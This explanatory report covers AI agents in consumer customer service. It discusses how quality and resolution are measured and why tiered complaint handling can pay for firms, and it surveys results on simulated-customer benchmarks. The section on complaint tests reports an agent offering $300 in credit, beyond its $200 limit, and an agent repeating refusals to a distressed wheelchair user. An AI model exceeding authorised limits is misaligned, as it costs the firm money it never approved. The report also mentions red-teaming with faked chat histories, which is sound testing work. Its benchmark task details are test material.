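# Can AI replace customer service in large consumer firms, and what happens to quality when staff are cut?

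## How a customer service operation works and how its quality is measured

Customer service is the part of a firm that answers customers' questions and fixes problems after a sale, such as a wrong bill, a lost parcel or a locked account. Most of the work happens by phone, online chat or email, much of it in large offices called call centres or contact centres. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, the United States had about 2.67 million of these jobs in 2025, at a median wage of $21.53 an hour. The bureau expects the number to fall by about 5% by 2035.

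In the last few years, large consumer firms have begun to hand part of this work to software built on large language models, which are AI systems that read and write ordinary text. Some have cut staff as a result. The industry calls both the people and the software "agents", which makes its claims hard to follow. In this report, a support worker is a human who answers customers by phone, chat or email, and an AI agent is a language-model system that talks to customers and can act on their accounts, for example by issuing refunds. It is hard to establish whether an AI agent can do a support worker's job, because firms count solved problems in several ways, and some of these include cases where the customer gave up.

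### The path of one contact

A broadband customer in Britain who is billed for a router she has already returned will probably phone her provider. Ofcom, the UK telecoms regulator, reported in *Comparing customer service* (2025) that calls made up 86% of the contacts between broadband and landline customers and their providers in 2024.

A recorded menu asks the caller what the call is about, and an automatic distributor uses her answer to place her in a queue for the right team, such as billing. In 2024 the average wait was about two minutes, and 7% of callers hung up before they reached anyone. The length of the queue depends on how well the firm has matched its staff to its forecast of calls. The menu may send her to the wrong team, or the worker who answers may find that the problem belongs to another department, and then she joins a second queue. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call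 Centers with Transfers* (Ata and Kaşıkaralar, 2026) models this process with data from a large US bank, where about 2.6% of the contacts that workers handled involved a transfer. It also cites earlier research on one type of call at a similar bank, where individual workers transferred between 3.8% and 36.9% of their callers.

First-line workers usually have short on-the-job training, a set of standard procedures and limited powers. They may be able to credit a small sum, for example, but not to waive a contract. They pass contacts that need more skill or authority to a specialist or a supervisor, which the industry calls escalation.

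If the firm still refuses to drop the charge, the customer can take the case to an independent dispute scheme. UK telecoms firms must belong to one of the two that Ofcom has approved, the Communications Ombudsman and CISAS. Since 8 April 2026 customers have had to wait six weeks instead of eight before using a scheme, a change announced in Ofcom's *Quicker complaints resolution and more money in your pocket* (2026).

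### Who does the work, and what a contact costs

Large firms staff some customer service centres themselves and buy the rest of the work from contractors, at home or in countries with lower wages. In the US, about 8% of customer support workers are in business support services, the industry that includes call centres run for other firms. Their median wage is $17.68 an hour, 18% below the median for the whole occupation. Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, relies on about 38,000 remote gig workers and pays them by the chat, with a bonus for quality, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

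Firms have traditionally run call centres as cost centres. Ata and Kaşıkaralar describe the manager's task as spending as little as possible while meeting a speed target, such as answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds. This kind of target measures how long callers wait but not whether they get what they need.

Workers' time is the main cost of customer service. At the US median wage, a ten-minute call costs about $3.60 in pay. *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (Moncus, 2024), a study for the research firm Gartner, put the median full cost of a contact that a worker handles by phone, chat or email at $13.50. The difference presumably covers training, supervisors, software and the time workers spend waiting for calls. The median for self-service, where customers use a help page, an app or an automated system instead of a worker, was $1.84. This lower cost is the main commercial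 reason to automate.

### What an AI agent does

Suppose the same customer types her complaint into a chat window, and an AI agent handles it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a language model with written instructions and a set of tools. The instructions contain the firm's policies, which developers can adapt from the procedures that support workers already follow. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, such as a function that fetches a bill or starts a refund.

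The model starts with the customer's message and the instructions. It can't see her account, so it calls a tool that fetches the bill and returns it as text. It may call another to check whether the warehouse has logged the router. It then applies the refund policy to what it has found, asks her a question if something is missing, calls the tool that credits her account, and writes her a reply. The software keeps running the model and the tools it calls until the model replies without calling another tool, or until there is an error or the limit on the number of turns is reached.

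The firm decides in advance when a person must take over. OpenAI recommends a handover when the AI agent keeps failing, such as when it has not understood the request after several attempts, and before any step that is costly or hard to undo, such as a large refund or a cancelled order. Taobao also runs monitoring programs during the conversation. Wang and colleagues describe one that scans the customer's words for frustration and another that looks for a change in the request. Either can pass the chat to a support worker, who can also step in without an alert. The worker then finishes the chat.

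Older chatbots do much less. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 review of banks' chatbots by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains that the simple kind follows a decision tree or looks for keywords, then gives a reply written in advance. Our customer would get a menu (pay a bill, check a balance, report a fault) and, if none of the options fitted, the same menu again. Bank customers complained to the bureau about being stuck in these "doom loops" with no way to reach a person. Language models handle unscripted problems far better, but the bureau warned that they can produce fluent answers that are wrong.

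AI assistance uses the same technology to suggest replies to a support worker, who still talks to the customer and can ignore the suggestions. The worker can therefore catch mistakes before they reach the customer, but the firm still pays for the worker's time.

Firms use AI assistance more than full automation. The consulting firm Roland Berger surveyed managers in several regions for *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), and 54% of companies reported using AI in customer service. Of those, 44% had AI assistance, 39% had conversational self-service and only 17% had AI that ran a service from end to end. These figures are self-reported and depend heavily on what managers count as AI. A year earlier, about 95% had reported using it, and Roland Berger attributes the fall to a stricter definition.

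### The measures and their weaknesses

For decades, managers cared most about handling time, the average time a support worker spends on one contact. It is easy to record and directly affects cost. According to Call Centre Helper's trade press article *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, when managers earned bonuses for keeping handling time low, workers rushed callers, cut off complicated calls and avoided looking things up. Handling time is also harder to interpret in chat, because workers handle several conversations at once. The average Taobao chat lasted 462 seconds, but workers had about three chats open at a time and were active in each for only about 248 seconds.

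Automation introduced the containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a support worker, whether or not the problem was solved. A customer who got her refund in two minutes and one who closed the window in frustration both count as contained. A firm can therefore raise its containment rate by hiding the button that leads to a person.

When a firm announces its customer service results, most people assume it is reporting the resolution rate, the share of contacts in which the problem was solved. That rate depends on what counts as solved. Under the published rule for Fin, an AI agent sold by the software company Intercom, a contact is resolved when the customer confirms that the answer helped. It also counts as resolved if she leaves after an answer and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours, which Intercom calls an "assumed resolution". Intercom acknowledges that this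 can include a customer who leaves frustrated, unless the system detects the frustration and hands her over. It withdraws the charge if she later returns to the same conversation, but if she phones instead, the contact would presumably still count as resolved. Salesforce, the business-software company, has published differing resolution figures for its own AI agent.

Resolution rates can also depend on who is asked. Microsoft (2026) gives an industry average of 70–75% for first-contact resolution, the share of problems solved without a callback, transfer or follow-up. When Ofcom asked customers who had complained, 50% of those with a mobile complaint and 44% of those with a broadband complaint said the first contact had completely resolved it. Complaints are harder than the average call, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap of at least 20 points is a reason to prefer the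 customer's answer where there is one.

A firm can check any claim of resolution against its repeat-contact rate, the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set time. The studies of Taobao call this the retrial rate. It was 43% within seven days there, in a service run mostly by human workers. CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?*, another trade article, advises firms to count how many "contained" customers call back within 48 or 72 hours. The choice of window changes the result, since customers may take a week to notice that a refund hasn't arrived. The measure also misses people who give up for good. In Ofcom's research, 29% of the mobile customers who had a reason to complain never did so.

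Customer ratings, usually a score out of five at the end of a chat, are the most direct evidence of how people felt, but they are also the easiest to read too much into. Customers rated only 17% of Taobao's chats. These customers may be angrier or more grateful than the rest, and a customer can give five stars to a polite worker who promises a refund that never comes. Ratings are most useful for comparing groups that respond at similar rates.

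### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm sends all 1,000 of its customer contacts to an AI agent first. The AI agent handles 700 without passing them to a support worker, so the firm reports a containment rate of 70%. Over the next week, the customers from 210 of those 700 contacts come back with the same problem and reach a worker. The AI agent therefore solved at most 490 of the 1,000 problems, or 49%.

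| | AI contacts at $1 | Worker contacts at $6 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | 0 | 1,000 | $6,000 |
| AI first, returns left out | 1,000 | 300 | $2,800 |
| AI first, returns included | 1,000 | 510 | $4,060 |

There is still a saving, but it falls from 53% in the first count to 32%, and even that depends on assumptions. The 510 contacts that reach a worker are likely to be the harder ones, and if they cost nearly $10 each, the saving disappears. The 490 may also include people who gave up. On the other hand, the workers in the example solve everything the first time, which favors them in the comparison.

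A firm saves money by sending every contact to the AI agent first when the share of contacts that never reach a worker is larger than the cost of an AI contact divided by the cost of a worker contact. Here that ratio is one sixth, or about 17%, so an AI agent can save money even if it fails most of its customers.

Actual prices support this for now. Fin charges $0.99 per outcome, but that leaves out what the firm spends on connecting the system and keeping its instructions up to date. Some of those outcomes are planned handovers to a worker, whose time the firm also pays for. Gartner (2026) forecast that by 2030 the cost per resolution for generative AI will pass $3, more than many offshore support workers cost consumer firms. It expects data centres to become more expensive, vendors to stop selling below cost in order to grow, and firms to give the systems harder work that takes more computing.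 The forecast looks four years ahead in a market where prices have moved quickly, and it matters most to firms that already use cheap offshore labour.

A rough version of the same calculation is possible for self-service as a whole. In Gartner's *What Successful Organizations Get Right About Self-Service* (2024), service leaders reported that self-service resolved 41% of issues on average. If every customer tries self-service first, at the median cost of $1.84, and the other 59% go on to a worker, at a median of $13.50, the average cost is about $9.80 per customer. That is a little over a quarter less than using workers alone. If some customers give up instead of going on to a worker, the firm spends even less on service, but it may lose their business.

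## Why a firm may profit from making help hard to reach

When a customer gives up on a complaint, the firm saves the cost of answering her and keeps any refund it owed her. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019), the marketing professors Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu built a mathematical model of this incentive. They showed that a firm can earn more by giving its first-line workers little authority to compensate customers and making it harder to reach anyone who has more. They use the term "hassle cost" for the time, effort and annoyance a customer goes through to get a problem fixed.

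### The two-tier model

The firm first decides how much redress (a refund, credit or replacement) the first tier of workers may offer, and who may offer more. Customers then buy, and the product or service fails for some of them. A dissatisfied customer contacts the first tier and hears its offer. She can accept it or go through the hassle of escalating the claim to a manager.

The customer knows how much she lost from the failure and how much she would dislike another round of calls. The firm knows neither of these about any one caller, and it can't be sure she is telling the truth. Adding a step sorts the callers, because people with large losses tend to go on to the manager and people with small losses tend to stop. The firm therefore makes large payments mainly to those who care enough to ask twice.

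Some people with valid claims stop too, because escalating is only worthwhile if the extra money outweighs the trouble. If the first tier offers F, a manager would pay M, and the customer's hassle cost is h, she escalates only when M − F is greater than h. A customer with a $60 claim and a $20 offer can gain $40 by escalating, so she does better to take the $20 if avoiding another hour on the phone is worth more than $40 to her. If the first tier can offer nothing, she may give up altogether for the same reason.

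The firm also faces fewer false claims. If a shop makes customers bring in a faulty laptop before refunding them, a customer whose laptop works has little reason to ask for a refund.

In *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (2016), an early summary of the work, Dukes stated that tiered complaint handling is profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough. If reaching a manager took no effort, everyone would escalate and the firm would pay in full anyway. He also found that the first tier gets more authority when the product is more expensive. In that version the firm has to honour legitimate complaints, so it presumably saves money because some customers don't press for everything they could get, not because it refuses anyone outright.

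### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a firm owes 1,000 customers $60 each. First-tier workers can pay at most $20, managers pay the full $60, and customers' hassle costs range evenly from $0 to $80. A customer escalates if her hassle cost is less than the extra $40 she would get, so half of them do. The firm pays $30,000 to the 500 who escalate and $10,000 to the 500 who settle for $20, a total of $40,000 instead of $60,000.

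Customers lose more than the firm gains. Those who settle give up $20,000, which the firm saves. Those who escalate get their money, but the time and annoyance amount to an average loss of $20 each, or $10,000 in total, which no one gains.

The $20 limit costs the firm the least. If the first tier could pay nothing, three quarters of the customers would escalate and the firm would pay $45,000. A $40 limit would also cost $45,000, because the firm would overpay customers who would have settled for less. A partial refund saves the firm money by stopping customers who would otherwise have fought for the whole sum. If the claims were for $100 each, the cheapest limit would rise to $60, which fits Dukes's result about expensive products.

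The calculation so far assumes that no customers leave. If each lost customer costs the firm $300 in future profit, losing 67 of the 500 who settled, about 13%, cancels the $20,000 saving. Escalations also take up workers' time. At Gartner's median of $13.50 each, 500 escalations cost $6,750, and the firm then breaks even if about 9% of the 500 leave.

### Evidence from service departments and markets

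Starting in 2015, Dukes and Zhu studied service departments at more than a dozen finance, technology and travel companies and interviewed call centre managers. According to their article *Why is customer service so bad?*, most of the departments had at least two tiers, and first-tier workers could typically pay only limited compensation. At an Indian call centre serving a seller of language-learning products, first-tier workers could offer a replacement or report on an order but could not give refunds. They told callers who insisted on a refund to phone the US headquarters during business hours.

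Customers are less likely to leave when they have nowhere better to go. In *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay* (2019), Dukes and Zhu argued that firms are more likely to use tiers, and to profit from them, where competition is weak. They pointed to surveys in which Americans were most frustrated with airlines and with internet, cable and phone companies. Many of these firms face few rivals, but their customers also deal with delays, outages and monthly bills, so they have more to complain about.

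Firms that depend on customers staying for years have a reason to make help easier to reach. Zhu told the University of Minnesota's news service that such firms use fewer tiers of customer service and offer more redress, and probably charge higher prices to pay for it.

Dukes has since applied the argument to automation. He told Financial History (2024) that when a few large companies dominate a market and one of them moves its phone service to chatbots, the others have an incentive to follow. A customer fed up with one chatbot would then only be switching to another.

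### Other explanations

Cost saving can also explain much of this behaviour. Even in technical support, where no refund is at stake, firms have customers speak to cheaper workers before they reach expensive specialists. Calls arrive at random, so some queues are unavoidable, as Dukes and Zhu acknowledge. Amas Tenumah, a customer service consultant, told Fortune (2024) that most companies see no financial upside in good service. He compared it to rubbish collection, saying that nobody moves house to get it, but people might leave if it stopped.

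Scott Broetzmann, whose firm runs a regular survey of angry American customers, doubts that service has declined as much as people think. People make more transactions than they used to, so more of them go wrong, and a few rich companies such as Amazon have raised expectations that others can't meet. He also blames companies where no senior manager is responsible for customers.

The two accounts predict different refund policies. A firm that only wanted to cut service costs would let first-line workers pay any refund they could verify, because each escalation adds a second and usually more expensive conversation. The language-learning company instead sent refund requests from a cheap call centre to an American office. Service costs alone don't easily explain this, but fear of fraud could.

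It is harder to establish whether firms make help hard to reach on purpose. In 2019 Dukes and Zhu wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that "a subset of companies purposely make callers jump through hoops" in the hope that they will give up. But according to the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020), Dukes and Zhu had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not independently measured service across industries. Their interviews are good evidence that tiers are common, but much weaker evidence of why firms adopt them. A firm could also end up with the same design without planning it, by keeping whatever change lowered its refund bill.

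Hidden cancellation links are a clearer sign of intent. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, notes that many companies make it difficult to find the link that ends a subscription. Processing an online cancellation takes almost no staff time, so a company gains little from hiding the link except the revenue it would otherwise lose. The article argues that policing such practices one by one can sometimes work but is not enough. A later section covers laws that limit these obstacles.

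Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) offer an indirect test, because the bureau forwards them to the company and expects a written answer. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), 93% of people who complained about a credit card in 2025 said they had first tried to resolve the problem with the company. Companies then gave relief in 31% of cases: money in 12% and other relief, such as a corrected account, in 19%. So a good number of people who complained to the CFPB got relief they had apparently failed to get by asking the company directly. Some described several transfers, long waits and repeated calls.

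The model predicts that pattern, but careless first-line service would produce it too. These customers are also unusually persistent, and companies rejected most of the claims. In complaints about credit reports, the CFPB has found that consumers and companies disagree about how often the consumer contacted the company first.

There is some evidence that a bad reputation costs firms money. Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2025) found that banks under the CFPB's supervision lost uninsured deposits, the part of a balance above the government's guarantee, when it disclosed complaints about them. The banks responded by offering higher interest rates. Deposit losses were larger when the complaints concerned bank accounts.

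Those depositors have large balances and good reason to watch their bank closely. A customer with a $60 dispute may never look at the bureau's complaints database, which will soon contain less information. In August 2026 the bureau said it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints because the accounts are one-sided, as Berry reported in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (2026).

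### What an AI agent changes

In 2019, before firms had language models that could hold a useful conversation, Dukes and Zhu described chatbots as the new first tier of customer service. They said that some call centres used software to judge a caller's anger from the tone and pace of her voice, and transferred her to an experienced worker when she seemed likely to leave. "They will only transfer you when you are about to explode," Zhu told the Star Tribune. A firm that sorts callers this way compensates the angriest callers, who don't necessarily have the best claims. Dukes and Zhu cite evidence that African American and Latino customers are less inclined to complain and that older people struggle more with online forms, so these groups would probably get less compensation.

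A firm can also let an AI agent pay the refunds. The table extends the invented example to four designs, assuming each contact costs $13.50 with a worker and $1 with an AI agent.

| First tier | First contacts | Escalations | Redress | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who can pay $60 | $13,500 | $0 | $60,000 | $73,500 |
| Workers who can pay $20 | $13,500 | $6,750 | $40,000 | $60,250 |
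| AI agent that can pay $60 | $1,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $61,000 |
| AI agent that can pay $20 | $1,000 | $6,750 | $40,000 | $47,750 |

A firm that now uses workers with a $20 limit could switch to an AI agent that pays everyone in full at almost the same cost. Customers would be $30,000 better off, counting the hassle they avoid. But the firm would save another $13,250 by keeping the limit, the same amount the limit saves with human workers. In this example, automation lowers the cost of both designs equally, so the firm's incentive to restrict refunds doesn't change. That incentive could weaken if more customers leave, which may happen if people dislike being stopped by a machine more than by a person, or suspect that the machine is there to serve the firm.

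A firm might pay small claims at once and still make large ones difficult. Some insurers already use AI to settle small claims within 30 seconds, because checking them would cost more than it could save. With a large claim, the insurer has more to gain by looking for reasons to pay less. An AI agent that pays immediately may also attract false claims, which gives an honest firm a reason to keep some checks.

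### When customers use AI to complain

Customers can use the same technology to lower their own hassle costs. A chatbot can draft a complaint in a minute or find the relevant rule, and some AI systems can also fill in the form. Suppose this halves everyone's hassle cost in the example, to a range of $0 to $40. With a $20 limit, all 1,000 customers would escalate, and the design with the limited AI agent would cost the firm $74,500, far more than paying everyone at the first contact. Raising the limit to $40 would restore a saving of only $3,250, which the loss of 11 customers would wipe out.

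The best evidence on whether AI helps people win comes from complaints to the CFPB. In an early version of *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin ran commercial AI-detection software on 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if the software scored it at least 99%. The AI-written share was close to zero before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached 9.8% by March 2024. Use grew first in areas where many people have limited English.

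Among complaints sent after ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of those probably written with AI won some relief, compared with 39.9% of those probably written without it. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the writing may not have caused the gap. To separate the effect of the writing from that of the writer, Shin and his co-authors used internet access and English proficiency in each complainant's ZIP code. These help predict who uses AI and, once income, education and employment are held constant, should not otherwise affect how a bank responds.

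The published version, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), estimates on this basis that using AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9. It also finds that people who used AI would otherwise have tended to do worse. The estimate is invalid if banks treat complaints from areas with limited English differently for some other reason, which is hard to rule out. In three online experiments with 1,010 Americans, AI improved a complaint's chances by presenting it better without changing the facts, which makes the result more believable. Relief here includes corrections as well as money. At most a tenth of complaints were AI-written during the period studied, and good writing may count for less once nearly all complaints are well written.

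Use has probably grown a lot since then. Sandle (2026), in *The rise of the AI-powered consumer is reshaping customer service*, reports that more than half of consumers now use AI to help with customer service queries. That figure covers much more than writing formal complaints, and presumably includes asking a chatbot how to reset a router.

Complaints to the CFPB rose from about 1.7 million in 2023 to 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Most of this rise shouldn't be attributed to AI. Complaints about credit reports made up 88% of the 2025 total, and the CFPB mainly describes a rise in credit repair firms, which file disputes for a fee, and in social media influencers who give credit advice. It says that language models and AI agents are a further complication but doesn't estimate their share. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud, though one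 credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these.

Public bodies elsewhere face similar surges. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Iscenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The paper suggests that a flooded service can hire more people, use AI itself or redesign the way people submit claims. Firms have the same options, and a redesign can easily add obstacles for customers.

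In February 2026 the CFPB put pages of warnings in front of its complaint form. Experts quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* said the added "friction" would deter valid complaints, particularly from older and poorer people. In June the bureau announced further changes to the portal, as Berry reported in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (2026).

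*From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) finds a gradual fall in the share of bank complaints that end with money for the customer, including those about unauthorised transactions. In November, News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) reported that fewer consumers were getting relief even though complaints had risen. Firms may have become stricter, perhaps because cuts at the CFPB have left them with less to fear, or a larger share of the complaints may be weak.

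## Tests of AI agents on simulated customers

A firm that lets an AI agent pay refunds needs to know how often it will pay the wrong one. Developers can find out before the agent serves real customers by testing it on simulated ones, which are language models playing the part of callers. The best-known of these tests come from Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), usually written "tau-bench", introduced the first, which covers an online shop and an airline. Sierra has a commercial interest in these tests, but it publishes the code, and outside groups run them too.

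### How the test works

The airline in tau-bench is fictional and has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The AI agent works from the airline's written policy and can reach these records only through its tools. A second language model plays the customer and follows private instructions about who she is, what she wants and what she would accept instead.

In one of the shop's tasks, the simulated customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. In her instructions, she is also in debt, sad and very brief.

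When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one end state that the task's writers worked out in advance. For Mei Davis, the only change should be the return of the bottle, and the AI agent must also have told her both figures, $54.04 and $41.64. The AI agent gets no credit for a friendly conversation or for promising a refund that never reaches the account. It can still pass after breaking the policy, for example by making the right return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

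### A change that the policy forbids

Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to move to a later flight. The airline's policy bars changes to basic economy flights, but the booking tool doesn't enforce the rule, so the AI agent has to. It should ask for her customer ID and reservation number, look up the reservation, check the cabin class and refuse the change.

The AI agent should also look for something the policy does allow. In Yao and colleagues' example, that means cancelling the ticket and booking a new one. The customer can cancel only if she booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or she has insurance that covers her reason. If one of these applies, the AI agent lists the details, gets an explicit yes, cancels and rebooks. If it moves the flight instead, the tool accepts the change and the customer is happy, but the task fails because the database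 contains a change that shouldn't be there.

The same policy lets any passenger change cabin by paying the difference. Read literally, it would let her upgrade to economy and then change the flight, since the ban on changes covers only basic economy. An AI agent that noticed this would serve her well, but a test that expects a single end state could mark it wrong. When Sierra released *τ³-Bench* in March 2026, it corrected wrong answers and ambiguous instructions in the older tasks. Outsiders, including a team at Amazon, had reported many of these errors.

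### Why one success is not enough

The simulated customer words her request differently each time, so an AI agent can pass a task once and fail it on the next attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured pass^k, the chance that an agent passes all k attempts at the same task. If an agent passes 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing eight in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. At 95% per attempt the chance is 66%, and at 99% it is 92%.

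The estimate of pass^k for one task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt passed. For example, if an AI agent passes three out of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain two passes, so its pass^2 is 50%. The overall pass^k is the average across all tasks.

Reliability over repeated attempts falls more slowly than simple multiplication suggests, because failures cluster in certain tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, passed 61% of the shop tasks on average. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed the same task eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. It did so nearly 25% of the time, so it must have almost always passed some tasks and usually failed others.

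A firm is better off if an AI agent fails predictably than if it fails at random. If the agent always fails at exchanges that involve two items, the firm can send those to a support worker, but if it fails one contact in ten at random, the firm can't tell in advance which ones to send.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks in 2024. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from its instructions, its score fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks but only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks, where it had apparently relied mostly on common sense. They also reviewed 36 of its failed shop tasks. In just over half, it gave the customer wrong information or filled in a detail incorrectly, such as choosing the wrong desk lamp. In a quarter it took the wrong kind of action, and in the rest it completed only part of the customer's request.

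Scores have risen a lot since then. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* ranking, which tested models from 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared the best score of 56%. By 29 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* ranking with 79.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 led AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* ranking in August 2026 with 91.9%. The retail version is close to solved, and flaws in the test may cause some of the remaining failures. These groups used different set-ups and versions of the tasks, so a gap of a few points between their rankings means little.

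Sierra has made the tests harder as models have improved. A telecoms version from June 2025, listed by its co-author Barres, includes tasks that require the customer to do some of the work, such as changing a setting on their own phone. Scores drop by 18 to 25 points when the AI agent has to guide the customer instead of acting alone, according to *DuplexWorld* (2026).

In the banking version, the AI agent also has to find the rules. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks for a fictional bank with 698 internal documents. A task requires about 19 of those documents on average, and some tools appear only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't read the right page can't use them. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but given her recent transactions, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it.

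When Shi and colleagues published the τ³-Banking test in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt, and no model passed more than 13.4% four times in a row. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score, by Claude Opus 4.5, was still only 39.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranking with 51.3%, about double the original top score and just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. A model that fails half of its banking tasks is a long way from replacing a bank's support workers, but scores have risen so quickly that this may change.

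Most customers of British broadband firms still phone, so tests need to cover speech too. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 of the shop, airline and telecoms tasks into phone calls. GPT-5 passed 85% of the tasks in writing. Voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI passed 31–51% with clear audio, and 26–38% with background noise, interruptions and a range of accents. Accents alone cut the performance of xAI's system by 38% from its clear-audio level but hardly affected Google's. The systems often failed at identity checks, because an AI agent that mishears one letter of a name can't get into the customer's account.

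Voice systems are also improving quickly. According to Sierra's *τ-voice* update, the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it answers. On *DuplexWorld*, a harder voice test from August 2026, no system passed more than 67.4% of the tasks in any of the six settings.

### Complaints where the firm knows only part of the story

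Unlike tau-bench tasks, many complaints have no correct answer set by policy, and whoever handles them must first find out what happened. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (October 2026), Ng, Hong and colleagues tested LLM agents on 2,500 simulated complaints of this kind about airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery. They built the complaints from public exchanges on X between customers and companies such as Delta, McDonald's, Walmart and Uber.

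The simulated customer knows the whole story, about 290 words long, and reveals it gradually depending on how the AI agent responds. The AI agent starts with a short summary and the company's record. It can apologise, explain, refund the price, compensate the customer for a loss, or offer a goodwill voucher or credit of up to $200. The customer leaves when she is satisfied or persuaded, or when she decides the conversation is going nowhere.

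GPT-5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on three kinds of fairness: how the AI agent treated the customer, whether the process was clear and credible, and whether the outcome was proportionate to the harm. The table shows the results averaged over the five industries.

| Model | Fairness score | Customers who walked away | Average goodwill offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.65 | 11% | $41 |
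| GPT-5 | 3.58 | 4% | $48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.10 | 11% | $58 |
| GPT-4o | 2.96 | 22% | $44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.75 | 41% | $38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.54 | 24% | $13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.43 | 43% | $39 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5 were clearly the best. DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher and offered about 15% less goodwill than GPT-5, but nearly three times as many of its customers walked away, which might matter more to a firm. Higher spending did not reliably lead to higher fairness scores, as Qwen3-32B shows. Fairness scores were highest for restaurants and retail, but goodwill was far higher for airlines and hotels, where GPT-5 offered about 4.5 times as much as in the other two sectors. Most of these models are well behind the current best, so the scores probably understate what AI agents can now do.

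All the models scored higher for the fairness of the outcome than for how fairly they treated the customer or explained the process. They tended to offer money before they understood the problem. Qwen3-32B made a goodwill offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when less than a fifth of the customer's story had come out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made one within its first two replies in 79%. When Ng and colleagues gave the AI agents the full story at the start, all three fairness scores rose.

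In one conversation, a customer had paid $399 for an airline lounge membership that she couldn't use. The AI agent refused a refund but offered $50 in credit, then $200, then $300, which was over its limit. Like the tiered service that Dukes and Zhu described, this rewards customers who persist, but no one designed it to. In another conversation, a 71-year-old wheelchair user reported that a driver had refused to help and insulted him. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave him a $50 credit, then repeated for three more turns that it couldn't refund the fare or confirm any restriction on the driver, until he left to complain to regulators.

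Written procedures helped the most. They raised GPT-5's fairness score from 3.45 to 3.92, though adding examples of past cases as well removed most of the gain. Ng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on good conversations, which raised its score from 2.95 to 3.58 and cut its goodwill offers by almost half. So some of these failures look fairly easy to fix.

GPT-5 was one of the agents tested, but it was also the judge and the main model used to simulate customers. To check for bias, Ng and colleagues had three other models score the conversations too. Every judge favoured models from its own family, though GPT-5 did so least, and the ranking stayed much the same whichever model judged. GPT-5's scores also closely tracked those of three human raters on 200 conversations.

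NatWest, a British bank, had more trouble with automatic scoring. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The automatic judge agreed with the bank's specialists 79–92% of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration; random answers to a yes-or-no question would agree half the time.

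### What simulated customers leave out

The NatWest results also hint at how much simulation can overstate an AI agent's accuracy. The best version of the agent was 30.6% more accurate than the bank's old phone menu in tests with about 3,000 simulated customers built from call transcripts. When the bank's specialists played the customers, the average gain was 16%. The specialists tested the agent over several rounds while the bank was still improving it, so simulation may not explain the whole gap.

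Lying by customers is hard to test this way. The airline's insurance pays for a cancellation caused by illness or bad weather, and the AI agent has to ask for the reason. A real customer who has changed her mind can say she is ill, and a check of the final database would not reveal the lie. NatWest looked for abuse separately by having staff attack the system, for example with faked chat histories.

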